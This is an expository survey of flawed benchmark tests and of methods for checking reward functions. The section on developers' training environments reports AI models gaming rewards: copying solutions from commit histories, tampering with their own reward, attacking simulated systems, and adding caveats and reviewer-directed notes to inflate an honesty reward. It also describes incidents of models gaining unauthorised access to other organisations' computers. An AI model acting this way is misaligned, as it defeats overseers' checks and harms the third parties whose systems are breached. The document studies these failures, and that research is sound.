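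OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports a second review, which covered the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any problem they reported. The review found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. In another 26, they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining seven had other problems.

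One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a function expects. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a programmer who solved the problem with a function of any other name would fail. Another task describes one error in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a fix for three errors, so an agent that corrects only the described error fails.

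OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, choosing ones that a strong model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the 500, which is a minimum because this audit didn't cover the other 362. A model's success on those 362 tasks doesn't prove that their tests are fair, because the model may have seen the original fix during training. For example, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't require, and the model recalled it from the project's release notes.

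### How much the first reviewers missed

OpenAI published the results of both reviews, which makes it possible to estimate how well the first one worked. Out of every 1,000 tasks, the developers removed 683 and kept 317. At least 16% of the tasks they kept, or about 52, were flawed. If all the tasks they removed were flawed too, they caught at most 683 of 735 flawed tasks, or about 93%.

Individual developers did much worse than that. A flawed task survived only if all three developers missed the flaw, and at least 7% of flawed tasks survived. If the three missed flaws independently, each missed about 41% of them, since 0.41³ is about 0.07. OpenAI acknowledged that the screening probably also removed some good tasks. If a third of the removals were mistaken, the three developers together caught at most 90% of the flawed tasks, and each missed at least 47%.

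These estimates are rough, particularly because some flaws are harder to see than others and three reviewers may all miss the same one. But they suggest that requiring unanimous approval from several reviewers can produce a fairly clean set of tasks even if each reviewer is unreliable. This requirement also excludes more sound tasks.

The developers were also looking for the kind of flaw they missed. They rated whether the tests would reject valid solutions, and the later audit found that many did. To notice the problem with `get_annotation`, a reviewer has to imagine a correct solution that uses a different name. This was easier for the engineers in 2026, because they started from tasks that a strong model had repeatedly failed.

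That help was not available in 2024. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o, run as an agent with the best open-source software then available, solved 33.2% of the screened tasks. When a model fails two thirds of a benchmark, one more failure is weak evidence that a test is unfair. By 2026, models failed less often, so a failure was a better sign of a flawed test.

The two reviews were more likely to find tests that were too strict than ones that were too lenient. In 2024, developers had no rating scale for tests that were easy to game, so they could mention them only in a free-form comment. In 2026, OpenAI selected tasks that a model often failed, but lenient tests are more likely to be among the tasks that models pass.

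### A replacement and a set of mathematics problems

In the same February post, OpenAI recommended that other developers use SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks. It withdrew the recommendation later that year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken.

An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, their tests and models' attempts at them. Software agents then examined these tasks more closely, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 tasks, forming an opinion from the description, the tests and the original fix before looking at the software's analysis. Their review found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

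The engineers and the agent review differed most over tests that are so lenient that an incomplete fix can pass. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent review. An engineer who thinks a test should cover more may be holding it to a higher standard than the task requires, or may have spotted something the agent review missed.

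Some problems lie outside the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analysis company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record earlier and later versions of the code. Even perfect tests would accept a copied solution, so a reviewer would need to know that the agent had access to the history.

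FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard math problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Software checks a model's answer against a stored one, which a person has to supply. In May 2026, the research institute Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were correct but had not finished checking them.

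Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* gives the result from June. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12 more, for a total of 42%. The rate was 43% in the main set of 300 and 38% among the 50 hardest. The final share may be higher than the first estimate because the human review found more errors, or because it also corrected less serious ones.

Expertise in the subject didn't prevent these errors. The mathematicians may have been able to solve the problems and still have made mistakes in writing them. A typical problem takes a researcher several hours, and a reviewer who checks only whether the solution looks plausible can miss an error that solving the problem independently would reveal.

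### When a benchmark's check becomes a reward

SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath are benchmarks, and these audits are not evidence that any developer used their flawed tests or answers in training. The same kind of check becomes a reward when a developer runs it on a model's attempts and trains the model to pass. Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people at AI developers and companies that build training tasks, and they report that the same task can be used for both benchmarking and training. One of their examples is fixing a software error so that the tests pass, as in SWE-bench Verified. One person at a company that builds such tasks said that requests for training were perhaps 10 to 20 times as common as requests for benchmarks.

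A flawed test can have a different effect in training than in a benchmark. In a benchmark, a test that is too strict makes a model look less capable than it is. In training, if a test is so strict that every attempt fails, the model can't learn from the task, because common methods work by comparing better attempts with worse ones. This wastes computing time but doesn't directly teach the model anything wrong. As with rubrics, a test that is too lenient is more dangerous, because the model can learn to exploit it.

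Developers can find impossible tasks simply by requiring that a model succeed at least occasionally. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. This removes many tasks with overly strict tests, but it can let in tasks that a model can pass only by cheating.

Suppose a task cannot be solved honestly, but a model finds a way to cheat in 2% of its attempts. The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts is 1 − 0.98<sup>128</sup>, or about 92%. The task would then look hard but possible, and only cheating would earn reward. Someone has to read the successful attempts to discover this, because a sound but very hard task could have the same success rate.

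The interviewees considered resistance to reward hacking the most important quality of a training task. One founder said checking for it takes many rounds of revision. The interviewees also described quality control as the main obstacle to producing more tasks. These are opinions from people in the business, some of whom sell training tasks, but they match the findings of the benchmark audits. Approving a check once, before any model has tried to pass it, is often not enough.

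### Developers' reviews of their own training environments

Developers rarely publish how many flawed rewards they have used in training. A partial exception is *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic calls a training task, together with its surroundings and reward, an "environment". By spring 2026, it was producing environments faster than its staff and automated systems could check them.

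In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its production environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process and required every corrected environment to pass a new review before returning to training. During this period, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix, for reasons including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

This figure is more relevant to reward approval than the benchmark results are, because Anthropic was using these environments to train models. But it is hard to compare with those results because Anthropic doesn't say how many environments it reviewed, or how many of the flagged ones rewarded the wrong behaviour rather than having another fault, such as software that failed to run. Anthropic was also reporting on its own work, and no one outside the company checked the count.

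Anthropic also reports that human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated monitors' warnings that some environments were flawed, so those environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Reviewers who see many false alarms may reasonably start to doubt each new warning, but Anthropic doesn't report how often the monitors or the reviewers were wrong. It has since begun to tighten the criteria for dismissing a warning.

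Watching a model during training revealed flaws that the earlier review of its environments had not prevented. In February 2026, Anthropic undid three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its work, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add disclaimers and caveats because they increased a reward intended to encourage honesty. The flaw in such a reward is easy to overlook because a reader might well consider an answer full of caveats honest.

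Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real flawed environments to find out what happens when such environments stay in training. In each one, either a model had exploited the reward during an actual training run or reviewers had found that a model could. The resulting model tampered with its own reward and attacked simulated computer systems to complete its tasks. In the cybersecurity simulations, it behaved worse than it had before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's released models.

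The experiment shows that flawed rewards can seriously harm a model's behaviour, but all 80 of its environments were exploitable, whereas an ordinary training mix contains many sound ones. The attacks also took place in simulation.

Anthropic suspected that remaining flaws in its environments had contributed to real incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers. It later found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in the most worrying incident, where the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing their task. Such reasoning didn't become more common during training. Flawed rewards are therefore a plausible contributor to the incidents, but the evidence that they caused them is weak.

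### Whether the auditors are right

An audit is also an expert judgement, and it can be wrong. Epoch AI estimated that between 5% and 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 25 to 50 tasks, were flawed. OpenAI later found 82 flawed tasks in just over a quarter of the set. Epoch AI was confident in its estimate partly because three people had already approved each task, but their approval is weak evidence if all three overlooked the same flaws.

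OpenAI's higher figure comes from a more intensive review, with at least six engineers per task. OpenAI had an incentive to find flaws in the tests, because its own models had failed these tasks and flawed tests would make the models look less weak. But it had also helped create SWE-bench Verified, so it was reporting a failure of its own screening.

Readers can check some findings without trusting the auditor. They can run the diagram tool's tests on a correct solution that lacks `get_annotation` and see it fail. If they have the details of a driving reward, they can calculate whether a crash earns more than staying parked. Whether a description is too vague is more a matter of opinion, because an experienced programmer may be able to infer a missing detail from the surrounding code. Audits would be easier to check if, for every flaw where this is possible, they published a correct solution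 that fails or a wrong one that passes.

The engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro also saw only tasks that the software had flagged. If 10% of the other 445 tasks were broken too, the share of broken tasks would rise from 34%, by the engineers' count, to about 40%. The engineers may also have been more inclined to find fault because they were working through a list of suspected failures. Mixing in some unflagged tasks, without telling the engineers which they were, would have helped estimate how many flaws the software missed. Adding tasks with known flaws and tasks that earlier tests had shown to be sound would also have measured how often the engineers were wrong.

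## Tests of methods that help people check a reward

Practitioners chose better rewards when they saw an alignment score, and researchers have proposed many other aids. Some explain the reward. Others choose which behaviour a person sees, or replace the question of whether a reward is right with a series of easier questions. Researchers have tested some of these aids with people, but they often use a simulated judge, a program that answers every question from a known reward function. Such a test can show that a method finds the right reward when the answers are right, but not how often people would answer correctly.

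### Explaining the reward

People can learn about a reward from its weights, from examples of behaviour or from a sentence about what matters most. Comparing these explanations requires a test of understanding, and Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, found no comprehensive one. In one earlier experiment, people had to tell the best plan from an adequate one after an explanation. In another, they rated how helpful, sociable and intelligent a robot seemed when it explained its reward. Such ratings can't reveal a misunderstanding. For example, the lay users who wrote goals and rewards for Rani and colleagues felt more successful with goals but wrote fewer correct goals than correct rewards.

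In *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), Sanneman and Shah compared many kinds of explanation in tasks of varying complexity. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (2023) reported that hand-crafted abstractions of a task's key features balanced understanding and workload well compared with other techniques. An abstraction of P23's reward for Hungry Thirsty might read: "Waiting at the water earns half as much per step as eating, and the agent can wait there for the whole episode." A practitioner would probably spot the problem sooner in that sentence than in the four numbers.

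However, whoever writes the sentence must already know that waiting at the water matters. A good format helps people understand what somebody has already worked out, but it won't reveal a flaw that nobody has noticed. For the cleaning robot, an equally clear abstraction would be "the robot earns points for collecting dirt", which leaves out dropping it. Generating abstractions automatically was still an open problem in 2023.

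A learned reward has no formula to summarise. In 2020, Michaud and colleagues applied saliency maps to learned rewards, highlighting the parts of an input, such as a camera image, that most affect the output. For the cleaning robot, a map might highlight the visible patches of dirt, but the viewer would still have to think of the rug. In 2022, Jenner and Gleave proposed simplifying a reward before displaying it. In the earlier example of an agent three steps from its goal, this could mean replacing the shaped rewards 1, 1, 2 with the equivalent 0, 0, 1, so that the reader doesn't have to check whether the shaping is harmless. Neither project tested whether its method helped other people understand the rewards.

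*Robots That Know What to Ask* measured how much people's demonstrations taught a robot, not whether people understood its reward. Participants corrected a robot arm after different kinds of request for feedback. In one condition, they first watched the arm carry out the movement that its current reward favoured, and had to diagnose the problem themselves. The researchers expected better corrections when an explanation named the features that the reward left unclear. To compare the conditions, they trained a new reward on each person's demonstrations and used the true reward to score the movements that the new reward selected. A participant who learns that the robot knows too little about a mug's tilt can demonstrate keeping the mug upright without understanding the reward.

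### Choosing what the person sees

Even when a reward is explained well, a person still has to imagine what an agent could do to earn it. Software can do part of this work by searching for behaviour that exposes flaws in the reward. Someone who watches a few random clips will probably miss a rare flaw, but a search for the behaviour with the highest reward might find it immediately, because an exploit earns more reward than it should.

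Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built such a search into a method called ReQueST. The software first learns from recordings how the environment responds to actions. It then constructs hypothetical trajectories, and the user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral. Several neural networks learn to predict these labels, and the method computes the reward from their average prediction.

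ReQueST looks for trajectories on which the networks disagree, those with very high or very low predicted reward, and those unlike any the user has labelled. Trajectories with high predicted reward are the most useful for finding exploits. If the cleaning robot's learned reward treats covered dirt as collected, the search can produce a clip of the robot laying a rug, and the owner can reject it before anyone trains a robot on that reward. This works only if the software's model of the environment includes rugs and the clip shows what is underneath.

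In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap in the opposite corner. It started near the goal in training and near the trap in the final test. The reward learned with ReQueST classified every unsafe position correctly, and the agent never entered the trap. The comparison methods could show the user only behaviour from the training environment. Their rewards classified none of the unsafe positions correctly, and their agents failed 75% of the time. The gap is large partly because Reddy and colleagues deliberately placed the trap where the comparison methods would rarely go.

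The users in these experiments were simulated, which matters particularly for a method that constructs its own examples. For each kind of search, ReQueST picks the trajectory τ that maximises

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how well the trajectory fits the search, p is its probability under the learned model of the environment, and λ sets the importance of realism. With λ = 0, the software may show the agent jumping from one place to another. This worked in the navigation test, but in a car-racing game the method did best when it showed only feasible trajectories. Reddy and colleagues note that people can find unfamiliar images hard to interpret and label. A simulated user has no such difficulty, so people may need more realistic examples than these experiments suggest.

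*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) used ReQueST with human feedback in a three-dimensional environment and reports about a tenth of the unsafe behaviour typical of reinforcement learning. This is encouraging, but it measures the agents' behaviour, not how accurately people labelled the examples. The method also assumes that people can recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states. They would miss a hidden danger, just as people missed that the robot hand only appeared to grasp an object.

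### Treating a written reward as evidence

ReQueST learns a reward from labels, but many designers have already written one. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants rather than as the definition. It assumes that the written reward works well in the environments the designer had in mind, then infers which true rewards could explain the designer's choice. A candidate is plausible if the behaviour that the written reward produces in the designer's test environment scores close to the best possible under that candidate.

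In the example of the robot that meets lava, suppose the written reward subtracts one point for every square the robot enters. The direct route crosses five squares, three of them lava, and the detour crosses nine ordinary squares. The written reward therefore favours the direct route (−5 against −9). But the designer tested it on a map without lava, and would have been just as likely to write it if the true reward subtracted ten more points for each lava square. If the probability of that true reward is p, the direct route loses 5 + 30p points on average, so the detour is better whenever p is above about 13%.

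This reasoning protects the owner only if the software can distinguish lava from other ground and the designer has written a reward that works somewhere. The practitioners in Booth and colleagues' study roughly met the second condition, since most of their rewards were valid in the easiest layouts. Lay users met it less well. In the main study by Rani and colleagues, most of their rewards failed even in the scene they had just watched, so software that treated those rewards as nearly right would often infer the wrong intent.

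The robot-arm experiment in which people did better with a separate reward for each environment tested this approach with people, because the software treated each reward as evidence of a common intent and combined the rewards. Participants still had to judge whether the arm moved well in each simulation, but they no longer had to predict how one set of weights would work in every environment.

In 2021, He and Dragan proposed searching for environments in which a reward goes wrong and showing them to the designer. This could have helped P23, whose reward for Hungry Thirsty failed only when the food was far from the water. Random placement may never have shown P23 that layout, but a search could have produced it immediately. The search can't help if none of the environments it can construct include the feature that causes trouble, such as a rug.

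### Asking about trade-offs

Designers can also avoid writing weights. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox start from a description of the task and ask why each objective matters until they reach the basic ones. For a car journey, avoiding traffic and avoiding construction both matter because they save time, which the designer can measure in seconds. An algorithm then picks the cheapest set of measurements that covers the objectives, and a person answers questions that determine their weights.

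To see how the questions work, suppose a passenger cares only about time and money. The reward is w<sub>t</sub> times the minutes saved plus w<sub>m</sub> times the dollars saved. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number doesn't change how the reward ranks options, so the only unknown is the ratio w<sub>t</sub>/w<sub>m</sub>, which is the value of a minute in dollars. Suppose a minute is worth between $0 and $2.

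| Would you pay this much more for a trip that is ten minutes shorter? | Answer | Possible value of a minute afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | No | $0 to $1.00 |
| $5.00 | Yes | $0.50 to $1.00 |
| $7.50 | No | $0.50 to $0.75 |

The first answer means that 10w<sub>t</sub> − 10w<sub>m</sub> is at most zero, so a minute is worth at most $1. Each answer halves the remaining range, and after seven answers it is less than two cents wide. With more outcomes, each answer similarly cuts the region of possible weights, and the number of questions grows slightly faster than the number of outcomes.

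In the driving example, comparing the three certain outcomes revealed their order but not the gaps between them. Shi and Knox measure the gaps directly by varying how much of one outcome a person would have to give up for another.

The earlier steps leave more room for mistakes. One of Shi and Knox's examples measures collisions by peak acceleration or by jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. A car that brakes hard for a child would score badly on this measure, while one that nudges a cyclist at low speed might score well. Shi and Knox suggest combining several measures when an agent could exploit one of them, but someone first has to notice that the measure can be exploited.

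The algorithm that picks the measurements can cause a similar problem. It counts an outcome as covered if the reward includes the outcome itself or measurements that cover all its causes. If speed and following distance are the only causes of collisions in the designer's diagram, the algorithm counts a reward for those two as covering collisions. This resembles the unsafe shaping that Knox and colleagues found in published driving rewards, which favoured a way of driving over an outcome. Shi and Knox report no experiment, either with people or with simulated judges, so it is unclear how often designers would make these mistakes.

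### Questions about imagined trajectories

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* describes a related method called EARS (Experience-Free Autonomous Reward Specification) and tests it in simulation. One language model plays a stakeholder and another plays a facilitator. They discuss the task, agree on a small set of measurable features and write code for them. The software then makes up pairs of trajectories by picking a total for each feature, and asks which one in each pair is better. One might be a long, strict lockdown that leaves few people critically ill, and the other a looser lockdown that leaves more. The answers determine how much weight each feature gets in the reward.

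Nobody has to run an agent, which helps when trials are slow or dangerous. But some of the made-up trajectories couldn't happen, such as a severe epidemic with almost no critical cases. The two trajectories in a pair differ in at most two features. The researchers expected this to make comparisons easier for judges but did not test it with people.

They tested EARS on pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic, with two target rewards for each. They measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient over 500 real trajectories per task. For comparison, they asked a language model to write a reward directly from a description of the target. The table shows the results for five of the six targets. In these tests, both methods used the same very detailed description, and another language model answered the questions for EARS.

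| Target reward | Language model writes the reward | EARS with answers from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic: critical cases, strictness and stability of the rules | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin: health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin: cost of treatment and risk of death | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic: speed, safe distances and smooth driving | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic: average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

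Describing the target in more detail often didn't improve the rewards that the language model wrote directly. For the health-risk target, the score was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with one that a careful person might write and 0.21 with a very detailed one. These differences are well within the variation between the three runs. The detailed description mentions a "non-linear transformation" of blood glucose but doesn't give the formula, so the language model may have had to guess it. The detailed description did help when the target was average speed, raising the score from 0.67 with no description to 1.00.

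A careful request is therefore weak evidence that the resulting reward code matches it. EARS usually did better from the same request, but it also failed on some targets. It scored 0.20 on the harder traffic target and 0.32 on the remaining pandemic target, which adds a penalty for tightening restrictions when infections are low.

The researchers also used 2,000 answers from a simulated judge that made random errors. EARS then scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two pandemic targets, and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin targets. These scores may be slightly too high, because the researchers fitted the simulated judge to the same trajectories they used for scoring. A person working as fast as White and colleagues' participants, who compared short clips, would need nearly four hours to make 2,000 comparisons. Comparing totals for infections and restrictions is probably slower.

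The paper acknowledges that it can't show whether people can reason about physically impossible trajectories, and proposes a study with domain experts. The experts should also be asked whether the list of features is complete. If the two language models leave out kidney damage, for example, answers about the other features can't restore it.

### Working out an intent through dialogue

The methods so far assume that people know what they want. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) instead presents a system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, that helps people work this out in a conversation. The system shows a person several different trajectories and asks for a short explanation of what is right or wrong with each. A language model then guesses which features the person is using and suggests others. After the person responds, the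 system asks about a trajectory it has trouble classifying. Finally, the language model uses the whole conversation to judge new trajectories, serving as the reward function.

In the first study in Blair, Larson and Law (2024), *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, 21 people taught an agent to behave respectfully while it picked apples in a grid of four orchards, each belonging to a different agent. In one example, the system guesses that the person cares whether the agent stays in its own orchard, then asks whether stealing apples or picking up garbage should matter too. In the second study, nine people decided whom an autonomous car should endanger when harm was unavoidable. After talking with the system, all participants labelled 50 scenarios so the researchers could check the learned rewards against each person's own judgements.

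| Method | Respectful behaviour (21 people) | Car dilemmas (9 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 68% | 65% |
| Same kind of system without reflection | 59% | 53% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Neural network trained on 30 labels from each person | 48% | 77% |

Each accuracy figure for respectful behaviour is the average of the accuracy on respectful examples and the accuracy on disrespectful ones, so a reward that classified every example the same way would score 50%. Reflection improved accuracy by 9 percentage points in the first study (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and by 12 points in the second (4 to 27). The second estimate is less certain because it comes from only nine people.

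For respect, pooling everyone's labels worked no better than guessing, which fits the finding that people defined respect differently. Only one pair of participants used the same set of features. In the car dilemmas, people agreed more, and simple labels worked better than conversation.

Blair and colleagues describe their method as sample-efficient because it used four examples per person in the first study and six in the second. However, it took longer than labelling would have. The conversations averaged about 16 minutes in the first study and 18 in the second, whereas 30 labels would take about eight and seven minutes at the participants' average speed. In the first study, on respect, the conversations produced a more accurate reward than labelling did. In the second, on car dilemmas, labelling would have produced a better reward in less than half the time, although participants may have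 labelled faster because they already knew the task from the conversation.

Reflection may have improved the results by helping people express an intent they already had, or by changing that intent. Several participants said that the examples or the system's suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Participants labelled the scenarios after the conversation, so a system without the reflective part might do worse only because it used an outdated definition. As with attempts to change how people state their preferences, the final labels can't show whether the system clarified the intent or supplied it. Asking people to label some scenarios both before and after the conversation would show how much their judgements changed.

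Even with reflection, the learned rewards were wrong about a third of the time. Blair and colleagues used GPT-3.5, and a newer language model might do better. But the study tested the rewards only on a fixed set of scenarios, which is a less demanding test than using the rewards to train an agent.

### Judging the result of a written request

Some requests are hard to express as an ordinary reward, even if the person knows exactly what they want. Suppose a robot should deliver all the supplies of one type before starting on another. A reward that depends only on the current state and action can't express this unless the state records what the robot delivered last. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a language model to write two rewards. One scores the robot's choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other scores how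 the robot carries out the subtask.

Thirty people without relevant expertise, 15 for each of two simulations, watched videos of the resulting agents and rated from 1 to 5 how well the agents followed written instructions. The raters didn't know which type of reward had produced each agent.

| Instruction | Ordinary reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver all supplies of one type first | 2.42 | 4.76 |
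| All instructions in the delivery task | 3.46 | 4.64 |
| Chop ingredients in a given order | 1.70 | 4.47 |

The ordinary reward's low rating on the first instruction is unsurprising because it couldn't express that instruction. It could in principle express the chopping order, but the language model rarely wrote the necessary code. Both types of reward received similar ratings for avoiding hazardous zones. The comparison covers only agents that completed their task, so it leaves out some of what the language model wrote.

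Qian and colleagues also measured compliance directly, a rare check on the viewers' ratings. Of the agents with hierarchical rewards, 77% fully followed the instruction about supplies, and 77% received top marks for it from every viewer. For the chopping order, the figures were 93% and 71%. Unanimity is a strict standard. If each of 15 viewers had a 98% chance of giving a perfect agent top marks, all 15 would do so only 74% of the time. The results therefore suggest that lay people can judge reliably when the rule is explicit and the video shows everything relevant.

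The participants never saw the rewards. Hierarchical rewards may also be easier to read, because a line about choosing the next subtask is closer to the original instruction than a line about coordinates. Qian and colleagues found that the language model made fewer coding errors with hierarchical rewards, but they didn't test whether human readers also make fewer mistakes.

### When consistency comes from the questions

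Several of these methods assume that a person's answers are consistent. Shi and Knox list consistency as an advantage of their method, because each question splits the weights that are still possible and either answer leaves some of them. Even careless answers therefore can't contradict one another.

Suppose a minute is worth $1.60 to the passenger, who misreads the first question and refuses to pay $10 to save ten minutes. The range shrinks to between $0 and $1 per minute. The passenger then answers every later question correctly, accepting $5, $7.50, $8.75 and so on. After seven answers, the range is about $0.98 to $1.00. This looks precise and fits every answer, but it is 60 cents too low, and no later question could have revealed the mistake. If the passenger has a 10% chance of a slip on each question, the chance of at least one slip in seven questions is 52%, although late slips do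 little damage because the range is already narrow.

The version of EARS that assumes error-free answers has the same weakness. It normally skips any pair whose order follows from earlier answers, because a consistent person's answer would add nothing. This means it skips the questions that could reveal an inconsistency. The other version allows for random errors, which training on many answers can average out, but the researchers chose the error rate themselves.

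Asking some questions twice would measure how consistent people are. Someone who is right 90% of the time and errs independently would give the same answer twice in about 82% of cases, so 20 repeated questions should produce three or four changed answers. Repetition would reveal slips like the passenger's, but not a steady misunderstanding like that of the owner who never sees the dirt under the rug. To detect that mistake, researchers need trajectories whose flaws they already know.
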